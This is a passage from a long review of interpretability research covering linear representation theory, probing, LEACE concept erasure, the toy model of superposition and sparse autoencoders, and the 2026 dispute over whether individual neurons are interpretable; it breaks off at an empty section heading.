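Their experiments on LLaMA-2 found the predicted right angles, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 1/64. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the pattern appears even where the theory gives no reason to expect it, and Lee and colleagues point to evidence that rescaling by the covariance can produce it for random vectors. The method also needs pairs of single tokens, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that no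 such pair captures a concept like truthfulness.

Park and colleagues clarified what a linear representation is, but not why training should produce one. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their theoretical model, each token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. If the trained language model gives the correct odds of "male" against "female", and these odds are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel, except in a part of the space that the argument does not cover.

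Since real odds do depend on context, they gave a second argument, limited to texts that settle the gender. Training must make the vector for "queen" minus "king" have a positive dot product with the vectors for female contexts and a negative one with those for male contexts. The same is true of "woman" minus "man". In classification problems like this, gradient descent tends toward the one direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin, so the two differences line up. The proof holds the context vectors fixed and uses a simplified loss, but simulated models also developed parallel directions when trained on such data.

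Jiang and colleagues also argued that gradient descent tends to put independent concepts nearly at right angles in the ordinary sense. This would explain why ordinary angles often give sensible results, even though the training objective alone doesn't justify using them. The theory therefore gives researchers who already use ordinary angles a reason to continue.

### Proofs for the last layer, tools for the middle

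All three theorems concern the vectors just before the final prediction. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for traits such as refusal and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer. Nobody has explained why. A researcher who cites the theorems to justify steering at the 15th layer is therefore applying them to vectors they don't cover.

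Researchers seem to treat the hypothesis mainly as background. Lee and colleagues classify four papers as giving theoretical support for it and nearly forty as assuming it to justify a linear tool. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to control models through their activations, calls the hypothesis the field's theoretical basis and cites Park and colleagues' framework to support it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that people often invoke the hypothesis informally or implicitly.

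There is little sign that these theorems changed any widely used probe or steering method. Difference-of-means steering got its own explanation within months. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed that any linear probe that does better than constant guessing must, on average, score true statements higher than false ones. Adding the difference of means therefore raises the score on every such probe, regardless of which one best matches what the model uses. The group presented this as a "theoretical explanation" of results that Marks and Tegmark had already reported.

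### Whether a model "contains" syntax

Probing has a more complicated history. By 2020 many papers had trained probes to show that a language model's activations contained syntax. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected that this was the wrong question. A network computes its activations *R* from a sentence *X*, and by the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about a property *Z*:

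I(*R*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Z*).

A network's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence does. If the network never maps two sentences to the same activations, they contain exactly as much, even if its weights are random. A sufficiently powerful probe would therefore find the syntax in both a trained network and a random one.

One response is to measure how easily a probe can extract the information. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's description-length probe measures this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender trains a probe on the labels sent so far and uses its predictions to encode the next batch. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending that label takes about 0.15 bits, while at a probability of 0.5 it takes 1 bit. The message is therefore shorter for a representation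 from which the probe learns quickly, even if a probe trained on another representation eventually reaches the same accuracy.

Yilun Xu and colleagues' "usable information" instead measures what a restricted kind of probe can extract. If a network encrypted the part of speech of every word, the mutual information would be unchanged, but a linear probe could extract none of it. Hewitt and colleagues applied this measure to probing in 2021.

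The inequality can't have prompted the newer measures, because Pimentel and colleagues posted their paper in April 2020, after Xu and colleagues' paper in February and Voita and Titov's in March. Experiments had already given people a reason to look for such measures by showing that probes could learn arbitrary labels and do surprisingly well on untrained networks. The inequality made clear why "how much information?" could not be the question, and it probably helped the newer measures to spread.

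### LEACE, a theorem that became a tool

Usable information did lead to one clear case of theory supplying a method. Researchers sometimes want to remove a concept from a model's activations, either to make a classifier fairer or to see whether the model depends on the concept. The usual tool, INLP, trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer detect the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a linear probe must fail.

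They prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, every activation has zero covariance with the label. The "if" direction has a short proof. Under a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. If all the means are the same, the probe gives them all the same score, so it can't do better than guessing that score for every example.

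There are many ways to make the means equal, and LEACE finds the linear edit (with a shift) that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance. Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Over all the data, each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. To edit the point (3, 2):

1. Rescale the space so that the data vary equally in all directions and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The point moves to about (1.94, 0.94).
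2. Find the part of the point that lies along the rescaled difference between the class means, which is about (1.58, −0.42).
3. Undo the rescaling for that part, which gives (2, 0).
4. Subtract it from the original point, leaving (1, 2).

In this example, LEACE maps each point (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*x*₂/2, *x*₂), which moves both class means to (0, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the means equal, but its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. LEACE changes the points less because the two coordinates are correlated, and it keeps *x*₂/2, the best linear guess at *x*₁ from *x*₂. Earlier designers had assumed that erasing a concept required a perpendicular projection, and the theorem showed that this usually changes the data more than necessary.

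LEACE also changed an experimental conclusion. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. The damage was greatest at layer 6 when they used INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, but at layer 11 when they used LEACE, which removed 17. This suggests that much of INLP's effect came from deleting other information. When they erased part of speech at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69.

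Some earlier methods, including one that removes the difference between the means, already met the theorem's condition, so part of the theory explained existing practice. But the formula for the smallest edit was new, and people still use it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main eraser, and a newer method, SPLINCE, keeps the same condition while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task the user cares about. A commenter on *Discovering Concept Editing Algorithms with LLM Agents* reports adapting the idea to a protein model.

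Despite this guarantee, a nonlinear probe may still find the concept, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can rank one group above the other. Suppose 90% of one group score 1 and the other 10% score −9, while everyone in the second group scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second 90% of the time.

### Circles, spirals and steering that fails

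The strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is about (0, −0.87). Moving forward one day therefore requires a rotation of about 51 degrees rather than the addition of a fixed vector. Other groups have found that models represent the numbers in addition problems and the elements of the periodic table as spirals.

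Observation prompted most of this work. The proofs don't cover the middle layers, so they didn't predict the circles found there. In a 2025 empirical study of when linear relations appear, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map captures relations that come up often in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Practical failures have also prompted research. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift between layers or languages and that their effects can level off.

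Theory prompted a smaller group of papers. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the causal inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in when two representations are considered the same. For instance, angles are meaningful if only rotations leave a representation essentially unchanged, but not if any invertible matrix does.

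Lee and colleagues want researchers to test narrower claims that specify the feature, layer, model and data. They also want researchers to say whether they are claiming that a linear probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. At present, someone who finds a feature that isn't linear can always say that the linear representation hypothesis was only meant to cover some features.

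## How a toy model of superposition led to sparse autoencoders

The theorems about linear directions mostly explained tools that researchers already used. A toy model of superposition published in September 2022 had a larger effect. Within about a year, several groups had responded to it by building a new tool, the sparse autoencoder.

The toy model addressed polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced circuits in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by reading the weights between its neurons. This worked where each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. But one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and a strong connection from such a neuron is hard to interpret because it could concern either. The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity*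 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The neuron is in an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that researchers could not multiply out with the algebra they used for attention heads.

Olah and colleagues had suggested superposition as an explanation, since features that overlap have to share neurons. Earlier in 2022, his group at Anthropic had tried to prevent this with SoLU, a new activation function meant to push each feature onto its own neuron. It made some neurons easier to interpret but apparently made others harder. The group knew of no clear demonstration of superposition in any neural network.

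### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to provide one. The network takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. The transposed matrix reads the features back out, *b* adds a constant to each, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

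*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance that the researchers gave to feature *i*. The inputs are synthetic. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Sparse inputs imitate language, in which any particular topic is absent from most sentences.

In the simplest example, the network has only two dimensions in which to store five features of decreasing importance. When all the features are always active, it stores the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

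Storing five features in two dimensions causes interference. In a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others have one of −0.81. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. Before the ReLU, and with no bias, the network's output is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The ReLU turns this into (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31), which has the correct value for feature 1 but also small positive values for two absent features. The trained networks reduce these values with a slightly negative *b*, and lengthen the arrows a little to compensate.

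If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the output is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0). The largest value is now for feature 2, which is inactive. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. With five features at 90% sparsity, about 80% of inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

This is closely related to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. Two numbers can't normally determine five. But if *h* = (0.31, 0.95) and you know that only one feature is active, it must be feature 2 at strength 1. Mathematicians had already proved that recovering *n* numbers, of which at most *k* are nonzero, takes on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) measurements. Elhage and colleagues adapted this result to their network. If *W* meets a standard condition and the network rebuilds its inputs accurately, then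 *m* must be at least a constant times

*n*(1 − *S*) log(1/(1 − *S*)).

The number of features that fit is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions and rises steeply with sparsity. With the unknown constant set to 1 and natural logarithms, the formula gives about 22 features per dimension when each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time.

### Calculations and observations

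Only some of the results come from calculation. One of these explains why the network needs the ReLU. Without it, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. If all five features are equally important, storing two and dropping three gives a loss of 3, while the pentagon gives 7.5. A linear network therefore never uses superposition. With the ReLU, and one feature active at full strength, negative dot products add nothing to the loss. The pentagon's loss is then about 0.95, which is less than the loss from dropping three features.

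Another calculation is for a network that has only one dimension to store two features. The network can use the dimension for one feature and always output the average for the other, or it can store the two in opposite directions. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*, the first arrangement has an expected error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. The second has an expected error of *p*²/3, because it fails only when both features are active.

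| How often each feature is active | Error if one feature is dropped | Error if the features are opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two errors are equal at *p* = 4/7, where the better arrangement switches suddenly as the features become sparser. Elhage and colleagues compared this switch to a phase change in physics, and networks they trained on the same problem switched in a similar way. However, they had calculated the errors only for arrangements that seemed natural. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found another arrangement, in which both features point the same way.

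For larger cases, the evidence comes from trained networks. A network trained to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, which surprised the researchers. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature, and as the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic. This result bears most directly on the original puzzle, since it reproduces polysemantic neurons in a network whose features are known.

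These results don't establish that large networks use superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their main argument was that the toy model fitted some existing observations. For example, polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where one would expect features to be rarer. They thought superposition would probably carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes.

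### Three ways to deal with superposition

The toy model also came with a research plan. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model, and so check, for instance, that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. If each feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would be enough. Since superposition prevents this, they proposed three approaches:

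- Train models that have no superposition.
- Train models as usual, then search the activations for a dictionary of directions, with more directions than neurons.
- Train models with less superposition, so that the search becomes easier.

"Toy Models of Superposition" seems most optimistic about preventing superposition. The sudden switches in the toy model suggested that every model might have a regime without superposition, and the paper described control over superposition as apparently the most important open question in practical terms. A penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from the toy model, although it raised the loss. For large models, the paper discussed mixture-of-experts designs, which switch on only a few blocks of neurons for each input and so can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

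Searching for directions afterward looked like an enormous version of a familiar problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning. The researchers would have to factor a table of perhaps millions of neurons by billions of tokens without knowing how many features to look for.

### Why sparse activations did not give clean neurons

About a year later, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that they had explored all three approaches and given up on using sparse activations to prevent superposition. Brian Chen, one of the group, had trained models in which neurons typically fired alone. This prevents superposition, because a feature can't be spread over several neurons if only one is active, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

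Chen then explained why with a small example. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and loses nothing. For the other three features it can only give each token a probability of 1/3, which costs ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82.
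- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always knows which pair it is dealing with and gives the correct token a probability of 1/2. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The model does better when its neuron is polysemantic, even though there is no superposition. Telling two pairs of features apart is more useful than recognising one feature and ignoring the differences among the rest.

The toy model could not have revealed this problem because it used squared error, which gives both options a loss of exactly 0.5 when applied to the four predicted probabilities. Adam Jermyn and colleagues had trained toy networks with single-purpose neurons without losing performance, which made prevention look promising. Bricken and colleagues report that later work on more realistic tasks traced this result to the particular task Jermyn's group had used. The toy model had therefore made prevention look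 easier than it was, and researchers found the problem through an experiment and explained it with the calculation only afterwards.

The example shows that polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, a point that critics of the diagnosis later used against it. But a single neuron is an extreme case, and the example doesn't prove that every sparse language model must have polysemantic neurons.

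In 2025 researchers at OpenAI returned to training sparse models, but made the weights sparse instead of the activations. Most weights in their small transformers were zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. They could isolate compact circuits for simple tasks, but sparsity made the models somewhat less capable, and the researchers found it difficult to keep much larger models interpretable. Chen's example doesn't rule out this approach, because it concerns how many features share a neuron, not how many connections the neuron has.

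### The first sparse autoencoders

Searching for directions afterward turned out to be more productive. In December 2022, three months after the toy model appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They began by noting that Anthropic's results suggested networks use superposition, and continued: "This motivates the search for a method that can identify those features." This is unusually direct evidence that the toy model influenced later work, because they gave their reason at the time and worked for a different organisation.

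Their method was a small network with one hidden layer, much larger than its input. It turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f* and then rebuilds *x* from a dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ:

*f* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Training minimises the squared error |*x* − *x̂*|² plus λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ, a penalty on the total strength of the features. Suppose the dictionary is the five pentagon directions and the activation is (0.31, 0.95). Feature 2 at strength 1 rebuilds it exactly, and so do features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours using feature 2 alone.

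A dictionary can rebuild activations well and still consist of meaningless mixtures, so it was unclear whether this method would find the right directions. To check, Sharkey and his co-authors generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions. To their "slight surprise", the autoencoder recovered nearly all of them. It still did so when they varied the penalty by almost a factor of ten, or made the dictionary up to eight times too large. A textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma already contained a proof that minimising a penalty of this kind can recover the true features. The Conjecture report mentions the proof, but the researchers were unsure what would happen until they ran the experiment.

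The results on a small language model were inconclusive. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, which had not happened with the artificial data. One of the researchers later wrote that the autoencoders had probably not trained long enough.

Two fuller studies followed in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), including Sharkey, applied the method to two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mainly studied the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples and then predict from the description where it would be active. On average, the features scored higher than single dimensions, random directions and the directions found by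 two classical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a second sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then patched feature strengths from that run into the run on the first sentence. They needed fewer patches with sparse features than with principal components to reproduce the second sentence's predictions.

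Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller model in more detail, a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons and used them to train autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. Their main run had 4,096 features, or eight per neuron.

One feature in that run responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responds the same way, and the one that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature.

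To find out whether this was typical, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. In another test, a language model used a description of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from that layer.

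These results are good evidence that the features are easier to understand than neurons, but weaker evidence that they are the features the toy model describes. As the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three, and larger dictionaries split it further. Related features also clustered together, whereas the group had expected fairly even spacing based on the toy model. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their earlier picture had been "missing something crucial" and that there might not be a correct number of features.

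### Sparse coding before the toy model

Bricken and colleagues describe the earlier autoencoder reports as a response to the toy model, and their history of the method supports this. They name one study that applied dictionary learning to a transformer before September 2022, and half a dozen reports and papers from the following year. Olah co-authored both Anthropic papers, so he and his colleagues had some reason to stress the connection. But the statement by Sharkey and his co-authors doesn't depend on Anthropic's account, and Cunningham and colleagues also start from superposition.

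The method itself was older. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had even used the word "superposition". They showed, under a simplified model of how people produce text, that the vector for an ambiguous word is an average of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each occurs. If "tie" means clothing in 75% of its uses and a drawn match in the other 25%, then

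*v*(tie) ≈ 0.75 *v*(clothing) + 0.25 *v*(match).

Because many combinations could produce the same vector, they used sparse coding to find about 2,000 directions that all words share, with only a few used for each word. The direction for clothing, for instance, also appears in "shoe" and "jacket". This work combined a theorem with a dictionary method six years before the toy model. Other researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors.

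Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) had also applied sparse coding to a transformer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, they learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT. Their co-author Bruno Olshausen had helped invent sparse coding in neuroscience in the 1990s. One direction in the dictionary was active when "left" meant "departed". By the fourth layer, a simple classifier using only this direction scored 96.5 out of 100 at telling whether "left" was a verb, about the same as the 96.3 scored by a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

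The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* cited neither of these papers. In a revised version, Elhage and colleagues call the work by Arora and colleagues the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks they know of. They may therefore have reached sparse coding without knowing that others had used it for a similar purpose.

The toy model gave researchers a reason to expect hidden features in the network itself. Yun and colleagues had offered their dictionary as a visualisation tool that could reveal patterns nobody had thought to probe for. Elhage and colleagues argued that the directions might be the units in which the network computes, and that there should be many more of them than neurons. If so, finding them is a step toward reverse-engineering the whole model. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries with up to 256 times as many directions as neurons.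 According to Bricken and colleagues, Yun's dictionary had too few directions to cover even the dimensions of BERT's activations.

The toy model also affected how people built sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and his co-authors first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Bricken and colleagues call toy models "crucial to our early progress". For instance, they discovered in toy models that the autoencoder's bias terms matter.

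Theory also influenced the choice of algorithm. Exact compressed sensing is computationally infeasible in the worst case, so a neural network can't be doing it. Bricken and colleagues therefore worried that a powerful dictionary method might extract features the network itself can't access. They preferred a sparse autoencoder partly because it resembles an MLP layer and should have similar limits, and partly for the practical reason that it can train on billions of examples. They credit Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on autoencoders while Anthropic still considered them one option among several.

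Theory redirected practice here, though the theory was a toy model rather than a theorem. Before September 2022, Anthropic's researchers had been trying to redesign neurons. A year later they were training dictionaries, and both they and the outside groups gave superposition as the reason. But the dictionary method did not come from the toy model, and the researchers who built the model had been more hopeful about the approach that failed.

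Researchers would probably have applied sparse autoencoders to language models without the toy model, perhaps only slightly later, because polysemantic neurons were a well-known problem and the technique was already in use on word vectors. One of Conjecture's researchers later guessed that their report had brought the work forward by 0.1 to 4 months. There is no comparable estimate for the toy model, but it probably made a larger difference because it led several groups to work on the same problem at the same time. Researchers then spent most of their effort redesigning the autoencoder and testing whether its features were useful.

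## The 2026 dispute over superposition in neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought superposition had made individual neurons hard to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped gather the early evidence for this, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread that evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that most neurons make sense as they are. If he is right, the toy model redirected researchers partly because they had misunderstood the networks it was supposed to explain.

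### A car among the dog neurons

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah were tracing connections in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Their 2020 paper used this circuit to introduce superposition. Cammarata writes that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

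He now says that no later neuron uses the combination. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains the new interpretation. The supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, as dogs and cars often are in photographs. To see what a neuron detected, researchers had generated the image that activated it most. InceptionV1 was trained on many more photographs of dogs than of cars, so the generated images tended to look like dogs.

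Cammarata reinterprets the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts in a similar way. He says it detects V shapes, including flames, a fireboat's water jets and the pointed faces of foxes, and that round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

People can find something in common between almost any two things after the fact. The V-shape reading is better than such a match because it also covers images with neither a cat nor a car. But two famous examples can't show how often neurons mix unrelated things. The original argument for superposition had the same weakness, since the published evidence for the circuit was a single case.

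### Smaller layers and broader neurons

Cammarata blames the other confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers mainly on the network's architecture. He retrained it with newer design changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were messy again, so better tools can't be the whole explanation.

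高 also describes testing what happens when a network runs short of neurons, which is when superposition should appear. He cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were still easy to interpret but had become broader. For example, one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This test is weaker than it seems, because in the toy model by Elhage and colleagues a network overlaps features only if they are rarely active, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Late layers are a better place to look for overlap because they contain rarer features. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. He never saw a small network combine cars with something unrelated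 in one neuron.

Even so, the toy model's features were independent, whereas different kinds of car look alike and appear in similar scenes. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with uncorrelated features, and that correlations affect how a network arranges features. A version of the theory that allowed for correlations might also predict some sensible groupings.

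### How "iy" led to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's own explanation for most of the remaining polysemantic neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new responses out of old ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. His example is a neuron in a language model:

1. At first, the neuron detects "iy".
2. It grows to detect "diy", which contains "iy".
3. It grows again to detect "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy" at all.

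In the finished neuron, the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" can look unrelated. Under superposition, two things can share a neuron simply because they rarely interfere, so researchers learn almost nothing about either from the grouping. If the neuron developed through recursive generalization instead, each response is related to an earlier one, which researchers can check by following the neuron through training.

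However, a series of sensible steps can end far from where it started. Whatever this neuron's history, a researcher who sees it fire has to work out which of the things it responds to made it fire.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Estimates of how many neurons in language models are interpretable have risen since 2023. That year, Cammarata, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI had one language model describe another's neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though these often have minor related responses too. About 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

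A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, so it can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Counting poles separately gives a higher percentage with one main job than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

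The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who counts the weak responses as separate jobs will find fewer neurons with a single job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on any single score.

Some of the change does come from better tools. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, so it didn't show that the neuron often fires when the word "boat" is about to appear.

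Much of the gap probably comes from the change in criterion, because a neuron can have one main function even if a short description predicts its activations poorly. Researchers would have to apply the 2023 measure to Qwen3-32B and the new audit to the older model to separate the effects of tools, criteria and newer models.

### The companion study

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied the experts (switchable blocks of neurons) in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

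They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

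Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the descriptions. For strong activations, the guessed activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair at best.

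Random text is easy to rule out, so the 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. A description such as "French cooking" would score well even if the neuron responded only to sauces. The substitution test is harder and closer to the test from 2023, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and Brian Chen's models at Anthropic had already shown that sparse activity doesn't rule out polysemanticity.

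Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons more useful than expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, which explains a pairing that would otherwise seem arbitrary.

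Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is some of the best evidence against superposition in neurons, because a neuron that served two unrelated features would tend to add both whenever it fired. Its output is always the same vector, apart from strength and sign.

### Doubts about the larger claim

Some people were very excited by the essay. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

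*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, includes sceptical replies to the essay from three other researchers. Christopher Potts of Stanford said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

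Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each part responds to is much less than knowing how the parts produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a writer using the name testingthewaters recalls that researchers wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. An average over ordinary text is a poor guide to such behaviour, because a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

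### More neurons for every token

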